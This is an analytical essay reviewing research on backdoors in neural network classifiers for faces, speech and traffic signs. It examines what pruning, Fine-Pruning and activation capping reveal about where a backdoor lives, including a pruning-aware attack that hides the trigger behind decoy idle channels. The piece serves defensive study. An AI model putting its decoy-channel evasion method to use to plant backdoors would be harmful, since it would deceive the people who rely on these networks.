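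The new network had a different architecture, and the researchers trained it with the Adadelta optimiser, whereas Veldanda and colleagues list Adam in the 2018 settings. Mehta and colleagues had found that Adam tends to leave more channels inactive than plain stochastic gradient descent does, so Adam may have left more inactive channels for the 2018 backdoor to use. The change of architecture could also be responsible. In either case, the complete removal of the face backdoor, the cleanest of the three results, depended partly on the 2018 network's architecture or training.

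## Does the pruned fraction show that few channels carry the backdoor?

The pruned fraction does not show that few channels carry the backdoor. The 68% to 82% that Liu and colleagues measured counts every channel they had deleted by the time the attack collapsed, including idle channels that had nothing to do with the trigger. A backdoor in eight channels can therefore collapse at the same pruned fraction as a backdoor in a hundred.

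### From the pruning curves to "few idle channels"

Five premises lead from the experiments to the claim that a backdoor lives in few idle channels:

1. Deleting the quietest channels in the last convolutional layer stops the attack while clean accuracy holds.
2. The attack stops because some of those channels carried it, and not because it is simply easier to break than ordinary classification.
3. The channels that carried it are inactive on clean data.
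4. There are few of them.
5. What is true of the last convolutional layer is true of the whole network.

Measurements show the attack failing before clean accuracy drops, but this does not happen in every network. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) studies networks that many participants train together, and tests attacks meant to make the network read a handwritten 9 as either a 0 or a 2. In a layer of 50 neurons, the attack aimed at 0 weakened only after test accuracy had dropped.

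The attack might also have stopped because it was fragile. The speech network had few triggered recordings to learn from, so it may have chosen the attacker's answers by narrower margins than the correct ones. Deleting almost any large group of channels might then have stopped the attack before it reduced accuracy on clean recordings. The activation maps make this explanation less likely, but the pruning curves alone do not rule it out because Liu and colleagues pruned in only one order.

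The curves also don't show that the deleted channels were dormant, only that the network could do without them. Those channels were less active than the ones that remained, but after a defender has deleted three-quarters of a layer, the next channel to be deleted may respond to many clean images. The network may still tolerate losing it because other channels detect much the same thing.

### Eight channels or a hundred

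People most often take the pruned fraction to mean that few channels carry the backdoor. Consider two invented networks, each with 256 channels in the last convolutional layer. In both, 82 channels respond to clean images and do all the ordinary classification. In network A, 8 channels respond only to the trigger and 166 respond to nothing, so the backdoor takes up 3% of the layer. In network B, 100 respond only to the trigger and 74 respond to nothing, so it takes up 39%.

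Suppose the defender happens to delete the silent channels first, then the trigger-only ones. After 174 deletions, both networks have lost every trigger-only channel and kept all 82 that respond to clean images. In both, the attack has failed, clean accuracy has not changed, and the pruned fraction is 174/256, or 68%. This fraction depends only on the total number of silent and trigger-only channels, not on how many are in each group.

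The number of deletions over which attack success falls is a better clue to how many channels carry the backdoor. In network A, the attack cannot begin to weaken until the 167th deletion, so the whole fall takes at most 8 deletions. In network B, the fall could begin at the 75th deletion and last for 100. If each of those 100 channels accounted for one percentage point of attack success, the success rate would decline gradually across 39% of the layer.

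But the channels may be redundant. Suppose each trigger-only channel adds 0.1 to the score of the attacker's target when the trigger appears. The network predicts the target if the total reaches a margin that varies across images, spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. Eight channels are then enough to make the network predict the target on every triggered image. Network B has a hundred, so the defender can delete 92 of them without changing any of these predictions.

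| Channels deleted | Attack success, A | Attack success, B without redundancy | Attack success, B with redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 124 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 166 | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| 170 | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| 174 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With redundancy, networks A and B have identical curves, so a sharp fall is compatible with few channels or many. Each separate step down shows that a channel was contributing at that point, so the steps give a minimum number of channels, but no maximum below the total of 174. Liu and colleagues call the fall sharp in all three of their networks but do not quantify its width.

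The fraction of neurons that must be pruned before the backdoor fails also depends on the trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) compares two attacks on networks trained on ImageNet. After 60% of the neurons were pruned, the success rate of an attack that blends a fixed image into the photograph had dropped below 10%, while that of an attack that uses a different trigger for every photograph was still above 95%. The second attack may have used more channels, but it could also have used the same number, each slightly more active on clean images and therefore pruned later.

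### Channels that clean images cannot put in order

A real defender cannot choose to delete the silent channels before the trigger-only ones. In network A, all 174 of these channels have zero activation on clean images, so no statistic of their clean activations can separate them. The order of deletion then depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the software stores the channels.

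If the order is random, the 8 trigger-only channels are scattered among the 166 silent ones and divide them into nine stretches of equal average length. The first trigger-only channel goes after about 175/9 deletions, or 19, the second after twice as many, and so on. The eighth goes after about 156 deletions, or 61% of the layer. But the attack may fail sooner than that, depending on how many of its channels it can spare:

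| The attack in network A fails once it has lost | Average number of deletions | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of its 8 channels | 19 | 8% |
| 4 of its 8 channels | 78 | 30% |
| All 8 channels | 156 | 61% |

The same eight channels can give a pruned fraction of 8%, 30% or 61%. In network B, pruning in random order hardly changes the end point, because it removes the last of 100 scattered channels after about 173 deletions on average.

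Breaking ties at random also spreads the fall in attack success over more deletions. If each of the eight channels in network A accounts for an eighth of the attack's success, that success declines in steps from about the 19th deletion to the 156th, as if the backdoor were spread over half the layer. Ties can therefore make a concentrated backdoor look spread out, which is the opposite of the error that redundancy can cause.

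The sharp falls that Liu and colleagues saw do not fit this pattern. A random order would put all 166 silent channels in network A before any of the eight with a probability of about one in 18 trillion. So either the attacks could survive on very few of their channels, or the backdoor channels responded slightly to clean inputs, so they were not strictly dormant.

A defender could break the ties by looking at the weights, since a channel needs substantial weights to detect the trigger and a channel shrunk away by regularisation lacks them. Rankings that use signals other than clean activation can remove a backdoor with far fewer deletions. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) cut the success rate of a *BadNets* attack from 100% to 0.20% by deleting 41 of the roughly 4,800 neurons in a ResNet-18 image classifier. This is much better evidence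 of concentration than the 2018 percentages, because almost every deletion had to help remove the backdoor.

### The missing comparisons

Four further experiments would help establish whether few channels carry a backdoor. Liu and colleagues had the triggers and could have run all four, but they report none of them.

The most direct test is to rank the channels by how much the trigger changes their activation, then delete only the top few. Deleting eight would end the attack in network A but achieve nothing in network B with redundancy, because 92 would remain. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) comes close to this test. It used the real trigger to find and prune the neurons whose activations differed most between triggered and clean inputs. In a network trained on German traffic signs, this reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 0% and slightly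 lowered accuracy.

*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a weaker effect from deleting the neurons in the final convolutional layer that respond strongly to the trigger. Attack success fell only from 81.61% to 48.42%. Lowering the threshold to delete more neurons reduced it to 42.99%, with a greater loss of clean accuracy. The strongest responders therefore accounted for less than half of the attack's success in that network. Neither experiment deleted neurons in order of dormancy, so neither shows how active the deleted neurons were on clean images.

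Deleting equal numbers of channels at random would test whether the attack is merely fragile. Eight random deletions in network A would remove an average of 0.25 trigger-only channels, so the attack should survive them. Deleting 174 at random would be a harsher test because it would leave only about 26 of the 82 channels that respond to clean images. Both the attack and ordinary classification would suffer, so it would be useful to see which failed first. If the attack also failed first under random deletion, the 2018 result might reflect the attack's fragility more than its location.

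Engineers who compress networks had already made this kind of comparison. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) compares deleting filters with the smallest weights first, those with the largest weights first, and filters in random order. When 90% of a layer's filters were deleted, smallest-first gave better accuracy than random order in every layer. *Target Aware Network Adaptation for Efficient Representation Learning* (2018) uses a ranking closer to dormancy. It compares removing the least active 10% of filters in each layer with removing a random 10%, and finds that random pruning generally does worse. But these experiments measured only accuracy on the ordinary task. Backdoor researchers do not seem to have compared the dormancy ranking with random order, even though the comparison needs no extra training.

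The 2018 paper comes closest to showing that few channels carry the backdoor in its pruning-aware attack, where the backdoor still works after many idle channels are deleted. This shows that such deletions need not break a backdoor. However, the attacker had trained that backdoor in a network without those channels, so one would expect it to survive their loss.

A third experiment is to delete the channels most active on clean images first. If the sunglasses backdoor sits entirely in idle channels, the network should keep naming the target even after it can no longer recognise anybody else. The speech attack would not suit this test, because it depends on recognising the digit. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) describes pruning the most active neurons first in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by discrete pulses. The backdoor survived in most cases. On one data set, attack success stayed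 at 100% while clean accuracy fell from 68% to 67%. Such a small drop means the deleted neurons weren't essential to ordinary classification. The result therefore doesn't show whether idle neurons could sustain the attack alone.

The last is to train each network several times from different random starting weights (seeds). *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports pruning results with standard errors, again for spiking networks. The pruning removed neurons in order of their firing rate on clean data and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by four points. The attack was clean-label, meaning the poisoned training examples kept their correct labels.

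In three combinations of data set and network, attack success did not change. The two largest average drops were 25 and 28 percentage points, with standard errors of 14 and 27 respectively, so the 28-point drop could easily be chance. Individual runs also vary more than the standard error of their average, so a researcher who trained only one of these networks might have seen the attack collapse or stay fully intact.

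Another useful measurement is the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger, which requires only the trigger and an already pruned network. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) plots this correlation in pruning order for networks that detect attacks in computer traffic. If the backdoor sits in idle neurons, the high correlations should come early. In these networks, pruning by average activation did not remove the backdoor, whether the researchers pruned the first layer, the last layer or all of them. The same plot for the three networks of 2018 would distinguish cases that look alike in the pruning curves, because network A would have 8 highly correlated channels and network B would have 100.

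### Earlier layers and shared channels

Even an exact count of the backdoor channels in the last convolutional layer would not show how many channels the backdoor uses across the whole network. Suppose that 40 channels in an earlier layer detect the edges and colours of the sunglasses, and all feed a single channel in the last layer. Deleting that last channel would stop the attack, even though the attack uses 41 channels. Conversely, one early channel that detects a yellow square might feed a hundred channels in the last layer. The backdoor would then look spread out, even though deleting the early channel would stop it.

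There is some evidence that backdoors run through several layers. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) measures how strongly channels are connected by the size of the weights between them, and finds that backdoor neurons tend to have strong connections to backdoor neurons in the previous layer, while clean neurons have only weak connections to them. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* also argues that backdoor neurons can appear in any intermediate layer and that their effects accumulate in the values passed to the final classifier. A defender who prunes only the last convolutional layer may therefore remove only the final part of the backdoor and leave the channels that detect the trigger in place.

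The choice of a later layer also makes the backdoor more likely to appear concentrated. If later layers encode features sparsely, as Liu and colleagues argue, ordinary features should also occupy few channels there. Showing that a backdoor is unusually concentrated would require comparing it with an ordinary class, for example by counting how many channels one must prune before a face recogniser can no longer identify a particular person.

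It is also doubtful that a backdoor always occupies whole channels. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a different ranking to delete neurons from a network with a *BadNets* backdoor until attack success was almost zero, and clean accuracy fell from 91.32% to 69.53%. Clean accuracy was 80.94% when they instead zeroed only the 70% of the selected neurons' weights that their method linked most closely to the backdoor. Many of the deleted neurons must also have helped classify clean inputs, so counting them as "backdoor neurons" would overstate how much of the network carried the backdoor.

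### What the 2018 curves do support

Pruning left each of the three networks with the 18% to 32% of last-layer channels that were most active on clean data. The curves show at most that these channels were enough for nearly normal classification, but not enough to keep the attack at full strength. The attack must therefore have relied on at least one of the pruned channels. In a 256-channel layer where the attack collapses after 68% of the channels are pruned, it could have relied on anywhere from 1 to 174 of them.

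## What happens when the trigger shares channels with clean images?

The pruning defence fails when the trigger shares channels with clean images. After testing it on three ordinary backdoor attacks, Liu and colleagues built new versions of those attacks in which triggered and clean inputs activate the same small set of channels. Pruning these versions damaged ordinary classification before, or at the same time as, it stopped the backdoor. A backdoor therefore doesn't have to use channels that clean inputs leave idle, but this result doesn't establish which channels an ordinary backdoor uses.

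### Decoy channels

The pruning defence deletes the quietest channels first, so it works only if the backdoor depends on quiet channels. Liu and colleagues asked whether the channels that clean inputs activate could also encode the backdoor. In their pruning-aware attack, the attacker removes the idle channels before training the backdoor, so the trigger has to share the remaining channels with clean inputs. The customer has specified the network's size and would notice if most of a layer were missing, so the attacker restores the idle channels before delivery and makes sure they stay idle.

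The restored channels act as decoys. The defence deletes them first, although they carry no part of the backdoor. In this invented layer of seven channels, A to D are decoys, and the defender stops once clean accuracy falls below 94%:

| Channel deleted | Average on clean inputs | Average on triggered inputs | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 98% | 100% |
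| A, B, C and D | 0 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| E | 0.9 | 2.5 | 96% | 100% |
| F | 1.5 | 6 | 91% | 90% |
| G | 4.0 | 7 | Not deleted | Not deleted |

The clean accuracies match those in the earlier seven-channel example at every step, so a defender who can measure only clean accuracy cannot tell the two cases apart. But this attack still succeeds 90% of the time when the defender stops, whereas the earlier one had collapsed by the fourth deletion.

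Examining the decoys would not help much either because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the same channels would be idle in an honestly trained network. Having many idle channels isn't suspicious in itself, since Mehta and colleagues found 99% of a layer inactive in a network that nobody had attacked.

### How few channels the two behaviours shared

In the face network, about 84% of the channels in the last convolutional layer were dormant for both clean and triggered images, a larger share than under the baseline attack. The remaining 16% or so handled both kinds of image. Clean and triggered inputs activated about 15% of the channels in the speech network and only 3% in the traffic-sign network, or about 38 and 8 channels in layers of 256.

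Fitting both behaviours into so few channels cost the attacker little for faces and speech, but more for traffic signs. These are the results before any pruning:

| | Faces | Spoken digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, baseline attack | 97.8% | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Clean accuracy, pruning-aware attack | 97.4% | 98.8% | 82.0% |
| Attack success, baseline attack | 100% | 77% | 99.1% |
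| Attack success, pruning-aware attack | 99.8% | 78% | 89.9% |

The baseline and pruning-aware attacks have about the same clean accuracy on faces and speech, but the pruning-aware traffic-sign detector is 2.9 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. A customer who required 84% accuracy would have accepted the baseline detector and rejected the pruning-aware one. Liu and colleagues describe the two attacks' clean accuracy as the same in all three tasks.

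The traffic-sign attack's success rate also fell, from 99% to 90%. The formula for untargeted attacks implies that the detector classified about 8% of triggered signs correctly, up from less than 1%. One possible reason is that eight channels were barely enough for both behaviours. But only one network was trained per attack, so chance differences in training could also explain part of the drop.

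The 84% figure also shows why copying a pruned fraction from another network is risky. In the pruning-aware face network, a defender who stopped at 82%, the most any baseline attack had required, would have deleted only decoys.

### Pruning the three networks again

Liu and colleagues then applied the pruning defence to the new networks. They left the pruning of the decoys out of their graphs, which begin where clean accuracy or attack success first falls.

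For faces, clean accuracy fell first, while the attack kept working. By the time attack success dropped, clean accuracy was below 23%. A defender willing to lose 4% would have stopped pruning long before that. Under the baseline attack, the same defence removed the face backdoor completely within that limit.

After the decoys, pruning removed the least active of the channels that clean images used. This hurt ordinary recognition but not the backdoor, so the backdoor either relied on more active channels or had more channels than it needed. Ordinary recognition is also the harder task, because telling 1,283 people apart takes many fine distinctions, while the backdoor only has to detect one pair of sunglasses and always give the same name. Even if both tasks used exactly the same channels, recognition would probably fail first.

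In the speech network, clean accuracy and attack success fell gradually together. Pruning had reduced the baseline attack's success rate to 13% while lowering clean accuracy by 4 percentage points. Reducing the pruning-aware attack to the same level lowered clean accuracy by 55 points, leaving the digit recogniser correct only about 44% of the time.

Shared channels would explain the joint decline, but this attack would show some of it anyway because it depends on recognising the digit. If pruning makes the network misclassify a 3 as an 8, the backdoor will produce a 9 instead of a 4, and the attack counts as a failure even though the network has detected the trigger.

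For traffic signs, pruning lowered clean accuracy, but attack success stayed high. The success rate would have dropped to zero if pruning had made the detector equally bad at clean and triggered signs, so the trigger was still causing many errors that did not occur on clean signs.

### Coding by strength

Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms by which one channel could both help to recognise faces and carry a backdoor, but they did not test which one their networks used.

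The first is coding by strength, in which the backdoor depends on how strongly a channel activates. Suppose a channel's activation is 1 on a clean image and 6 on a triggered one. A unit in the next layer multiplies this activation by a weight of 1 and adds a bias of −4, so it responds only to activations above 4. The clean image gives 1 − 4 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0, while the triggered image gives 6 − 4 = 2, which the unit adds to the score of the attacker's target. Other units without that threshold can use the activation of 1 for ordinary classification.

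A function capped at 1 would leave little room between ordinary and extreme responses, whereas ReLU has no upper limit. The threshold must also be higher than almost every value the channel produces on clean images. If a clean image produced a value of 5, it would activate the backdoor and the network would misclassify it.

Pruning can only keep or delete a channel that the trigger shares with clean images. Keeping it preserves the backdoor, and deleting it also removes a feature that clean images need. A defender could instead limit the channel's output to 2. The output for clean images would stay at 1, while the output for triggered images would drop from 6 to 2, which is too low to activate the next unit.

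*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen et al., 2024) presents a defence of this kind. It uses a small set of clean images to fit a separate ceiling on each neuron's activation, then cuts off anything above it. In tests on 14 attacks against an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average attack success from 98.39% to 3.20%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%.

They had also examined the neurons in one layer that mattered most for triggered images, and found much higher activations on those images than on clean ones. When they ran triggered images through a network without a backdoor, the activations were indistinguishable from those on clean images, so the large values came from the backdoor and not simply from the altered pixels. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, also start from the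 finding that poisoning produces abnormally large activations, and they limit those activations to remove the backdoor.

These results fit coding by strength, but they do not establish that the trigger and clean images share channels. Capping a channel that is dormant on clean images would hold its output close to zero, which has nearly the same effect as deleting it. Capping therefore works against a backdoor in dormant channels as well as one in busy channels. Cheng and colleagues believe that some neurons respond to both the trigger and clean images, but their average success rate is not enough to determine how many do.

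In a more informative experiment, against an attack called DFST, they set every neuron's ceiling at the same number of standard deviations above its clean average. A ceiling at 3.5 standard deviations kept clean accuracy at 90% but left attack success at 20%. Lowering it to 1.5 reduced attack success to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%, so many clean activations must have been above the lower ceiling. With ceilings fitted neuron by neuron, they reached about 4% attack success and kept 91.6% clean accuracy. Large activations are therefore a useful sign of the trigger, but in that network no single rule for "too large" separated triggered images from clean ones.

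### Coding by suppression

The second mechanism is coding by suppression, in which the trigger silences a channel that is normally active. Suppose a channel's activation is 3 on clean images and 0 on triggered ones, and the next unit multiplies it by −1 and adds a bias of 2. On a clean image the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the unit outputs 0. On a triggered image the sum is 2 − 0 = 2, so the unit outputs 2, which raises the target class's score.

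The activation maps in *BadNets* are weak evidence of some suppression, though the yellow square may have reduced activation in those channels simply by covering part of the sign.

If the trigger works by suppressing a channel, pruning that channel would switch the backdoor on permanently. Pruning fixes the channel's output at 0 for every image, which is what the trigger does. The next unit would then raise the target class's score on clean images too, so clean accuracy would collapse while attack success stayed high.

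The face results look somewhat like this, with clean accuracy falling well before attack success. One could check by counting how many clean photographs the pruned network misidentified as the attacker's target. Most of the new errors should be of this kind if suppression was responsible, but they should be spread over many names if pruning only blurred the differences between faces. Liu and colleagues do not break down the errors by name.

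Suppression alone explains the traffic-sign results less well. If pruning had the same effect as the trigger, clean signs would fail as often as triggered ones and the measured success rate would approach zero, but it stayed high.

Cheng and colleagues' results are also evidence against suppression as the main mechanism in the networks they tested. Capping can reduce an excessive activation, but it can't restore one that the trigger has suppressed. If those backdoors had depended on suppression, most of them should have kept working after capping. However, none of the 14 was the pruning-aware attack of 2018, so that attack's mechanism remains unknown.

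A backdoor could also combine the two mechanisms, as in the earlier example where it raises one feature from 2 to 3 and lowers another from 2 to 1. If other clean inputs also produce values of 1 and 3, neither feature looks unusual on its own. Then neither deleting the quiet channels nor capping the large activations would remove the backdoor.

### Does ordinary training keep the two apart?

The pruning-aware attack shows that backdoors don't have to use dormant channels. One counterexample would have been enough to show this, and Liu and colleagues built three. They trained only one network per task, which would matter for estimating how often backdoors share channels with clean images but doesn't weaken the counterexamples.

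The attacker removed the dormant channels before training the backdoor, so the backdoor had to use channels that clean images also activate. The attack therefore does not show that ordinary poisoning avoids dormant channels. When dormant channels are available, training may still tend to use them, and the pruning results for the baseline attacks suggest that it did so at least in part.

The trigger and clean images can also share channels when nobody plans it. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, retrained the sunglasses backdoor while varying ordinary choices such as the learning rate, batch size, starting weights and optimiser. Some of these choices produced networks in which clean images also activated the backdoor neurons. Fine-Pruning, which prunes a network and then briefly trains it on clean data, reduced attack success only from 99.98% to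 95.97% in the sunglasses network they evaluated, while clean accuracy stayed at about 97%.

This network's starting figures are identical to those in *NNoculation*, where the same defence reduced the attack's success rate to 30.12% but clean accuracy fell to 91.40%. If it was the same network, the results probably differ because the defenders accepted different losses of accuracy. That would fit a backdoor that shares channels with clean images, since removing more of it would also lower clean accuracy further. But Veldanda and Garg had searched for the most effective attacks, so their networks may not be typical of an attacker's first attempt.

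*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* provides further evidence from ordinary backdoors. Deleting the neurons that the trigger affected most removed the backdoor from one traffic-sign network but failed in two other combinations of network and data set. In one of these, clean accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor was gone, so many of the deleted neurons must have been needed for ordinary classification. The researchers left both failures out of their evaluation of the pruning defence, so the success they report overstates how separable ordinary backdoors are.

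*Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* reports a similar overlap outside image recognition. The researchers measured the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the backdoor. If separate neurons handled the backdoor and regular data, every correlation would be either 0 or 1. Many fell in between, and the researchers concluded that most neurons served both. That may be too strong, because a neuron can respond to the trigger without influencing the network's output, but the intermediate values are still hard to reconcile with two separate groups of neurons. These networks were not convolutional, so they are only indirect evidence about channels.

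### A small set of busy channels

The pruning-aware attack is a much bigger problem for the claim that backdoor channels are dormant on clean images than for the claim that backdoors occupy few channels. Triggered images activated only about 3% of the last-layer channels in the traffic-sign detector, so the backdoor could fit into roughly eight of the 256. The baseline experiments did not allow such a tight limit on the number of channels. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as concentrating clean and backdoor behaviour in the same neurons.

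The attacker chose how many channels to remove, so the fact that the backdoor worked with only eight shows what is possible, not what normally happens. With the same eight channels, the network also classified 82% of clean signs correctly. Judging only by the number of active channels, the backdoor was no more concentrated than ordinary classification. Testing whether it used fewer of the eight would require deleting them one at a time and in combination to see which deletions stopped the trigger from working.

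Later attackers have challenged both claims. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* describes an attack that also makes clean and triggered activity hard to tell apart. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a backdoor spread throughout the network instead of concentrated in a few prominent neurons. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists both possibilities among the limitations of defences that examine a network's internal activity.

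## What does fine-tuning add, and what does it reveal?

Fine-tuning recovers the accuracy lost to pruning and can weaken a backdoor in the channels that remain. It reveals much less about where the backdoor was. Liu and colleagues argued that ordinary backdoors survive fine-tuning because the channels they use are inactive on clean data, so training doesn't change them. But fine-tuning alone completely removed the backdoor from their face recogniser, and a backdoor can also survive fine-tuning when it uses no inactive channels.

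### Why training doesn't change a silent channel

Fine-tuning continues training the received network on clean data, usually in smaller steps. It takes more computing than pruning but far less than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet within an hour, while full training can take more than six days.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as that weight increases. Suppose a channel multiplies its only input, x, by a weight w = 2, adds a bias b = −3 and applies ReLU. The network then multiplies the result by another weight, v = 4, and adds it to the score of the attacker's target class. The trigger produces x = 5, so the channel outputs 2 × 5 − 3 = 7 and adds 4 × 7 = 28 to the target's score.

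Let e be the rate at which the error changes with the target's score, and r the slope of ReLU, which is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. The gradients are then:

- for v, e × output
- for w, e × v × r × x
- for b, e × v × r

With e = 0.5, two different clean images would give:

| Clean image | Sum before ReLU | Output | Gradient for v | Gradient for w | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
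| x = 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

The image with x = 1 doesn't activate the channel, so all three gradients are zero, however large e is. If every clean image is like this, fine-tuning leaves the channel as it was and the trigger still adds 28. (This assumes that changes in earlier layers don't raise x on clean images, and that no regularisation shrinks the weights.)

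Liu and colleagues used this argument to explain why pruning and fine-tuning work better together. Pruning deletes the dormant channels of a baseline attack, which fine-tuning can't change, and fine-tuning then repairs the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning can also change the shared channels of a pruning-aware attack, which pruning misses.

*BAN* (2024) also argues that ordinary fine-tuning fails because clean data does not activate the backdoor. It proposes disturbing the weights with noise designed to increase the error, and training the network to answer correctly despite the noise. Liu and colleagues had earlier suggested adding noise before fine-tuning, and pointed out that enough of it would amount to retraining from scratch.

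### Fine-tuning alone and Fine-Pruning

Liu and colleagues tried both defences on all six backdoored networks. Each cell gives attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, baseline | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Spoken digits, baseline | 77% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2% (98.8%) |
| Traffic signs, baseline | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |
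| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% (97.4%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.7%) |
| Spoken digits, pruning-aware | 78% (98.8%) | 52% (98.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% (82.0%) | 41.9% (87.2%) | 36.6% (87.4%) |

Fine-Pruning worked well as a defence. It never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it reduced attack success to 2% or less in every network except the traffic-sign detectors.

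The traffic-sign results fit the zero-gradient argument best. Fine-tuning alone barely affected the baseline attack but more than halved the success rate of the pruning-aware attack. Pruning before fine-tuning made a large difference to the baseline attack but only a small one to the pruning-aware attack, as expected if pruning removed only decoys from the network under the pruning-aware attack.

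The speech results fit the argument only in part. Pruning before fine-tuning cut the baseline attack's success rate to 2%, compared with 43.5% after fine-tuning alone, as the argument implies. But fine-tuning alone removed almost half of that attack's success, which should not have happened if all the backdoor's channels were silent. It also lowered the pruning-aware attack's success rate by less than the baseline attack's (26 points versus 33.5), when the argument implies the opposite.

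The 0% attack success after Fine-Pruning against the pruning-aware speech attack is also puzzling. If pruning had deleted only decoys, the network would have given the same answers as before, and fine-tuning should again have left attack success near 52%. Either pruning also deleted channels that the backdoor used, or the two rounds of fine-tuning differed in some other way.

These results undermine part of the 2018 paper's advice. Liu and colleagues write that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should choose the baseline attack, and they use the speech network as an example. But when the defender is scored by their measure, clean accuracy minus attack success, fine-tuning alone scores 0.555 against the baseline attack and 0.468 against the pruning-aware one, so the attacker should prefer the pruning-aware attack. Their advice holds for traffic signs, while for faces fine-tuning defeats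 both attacks.

### The face backdoor that should have survived

The clearest exception is the baseline face attack, where fine-tuning alone reduced the attack's success from 100% to 0% and left clean accuracy at 97.8%. Yet Liu and colleagues published this network's activation maps as an example of dormant backdoor channels. If those channels had been completely inactive on clean faces, fine-tuning should have left them unchanged. They explain why fine-tuning fails on some baseline attacks, but not why it succeeded on this one.

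One possible explanation is that dormant channels have low but nonzero average activations on clean images. Suppose one clean image in a hundred gives x = 2 in the earlier example and the rest give x = 1. The channel's average activation is then 0.01, so the pruning defence would delete it early, but training can still change it. The correction may even be strong, because a clean face that activates the backdoor by mistake raises the target's score, which makes the error e large, and a large v multiplies the gradients for w and b.

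The clean photographs, which came from YouTube videos, may well have included people in glasses or sunglasses. Training on each of those would have taught the network that sunglasses do not identify the target. Liu and colleagues also state the argument less strictly later in the paper, describing the gradients as only close to zero. Small gradients can still add up over many steps.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning changed the layers after the backdoor channels. In the face network, the trigger's signal passes through several more layers before it reaches the scores. Units in those layers also receive input from channels that clean faces activate, so their outgoing weights do have gradients. If fine-tuning reduces the weight between such a unit and the target's score, the trigger loses its effect even though the backdoor channel still detects the sunglasses. But the speech and traffic-sign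 networks also have several layers after the last convolutional one, so this doesn't explain why only the face backdoor disappeared.

Retraining only the last layer of a network can be enough to disable a backdoor. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) retrained the final layer of an image classifier on clean images and froze the rest. This cut attack success to below 5% when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training images, but a *BadNets* attack still worked every time when the attacker had poisoned only 1%. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) also describes a defence that retrains only the last layer.

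The successes also suggest that the backdoor features in the heavily poisoned networks were not strictly silent. If they had been, the final-layer weights attached to them would have had zero gradient, like v in the example, and retraining could have defeated the trigger only by changing other weights enough to outweigh it.

Min and colleagues have a different explanation for when fine-tuning works. In plots of the features that reach the final layer, triggered images formed their own cluster under heavy poisoning but mixed with clean images of the target class under light poisoning. They conclude that fine-tuning removes a backdoor more easily when these features are separate than when they overlap. Liu and colleagues had argued almost the reverse, that fine-tuning works when the backdoor shares channels with clean images.

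The two accounts could both be right, because images can form separate clusters even when they activate the same channels to different degrees. But the amount of poisoning does not explain the 2018 results. Half of the traffic-sign training images were poisoned, and the resulting baseline backdoor resisted fine-tuning best.

### What the gradients look like

The most direct measurement comes from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They fine-tuned a backdoored image classifier whose trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image. After 100 passes through the clean data, the attack's success rate had fallen only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

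They also measured the size of the gradients for each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, using a batch of 256 clean images, and ranked the channels by how much the trigger changed their activation. The gradients were very small in every channel, with no marked difference between the channels most and least affected by the trigger. If only the backdoor channels were dormant, the gradients should have been close to zero in the channels most affected by the trigger and larger in the others.

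According to Zhu and colleagues, a backdoor can survive fine-tuning because the network already fits clean images well, which leaves little error to correct. In the earlier example, this means e is close to zero for every channel, whatever r is. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, e for any wrong class is at most 0.001. The gradient of 4 in the table would then shrink to 0.008, even though the channel is active.

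Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that backdoor channels can have larger gradients than others. They deleted each channel in turn and measured how the error changed on clean and triggered recordings. They classed a channel as a backdoor channel if deleting it weakened the backdoor and reduced the error on clean recordings, and as a hybrid if deleting it weakened the backdoor but increased that error. For most of 50 clean recordings, both kinds had larger gradients than channels that served only ordinary recognition.

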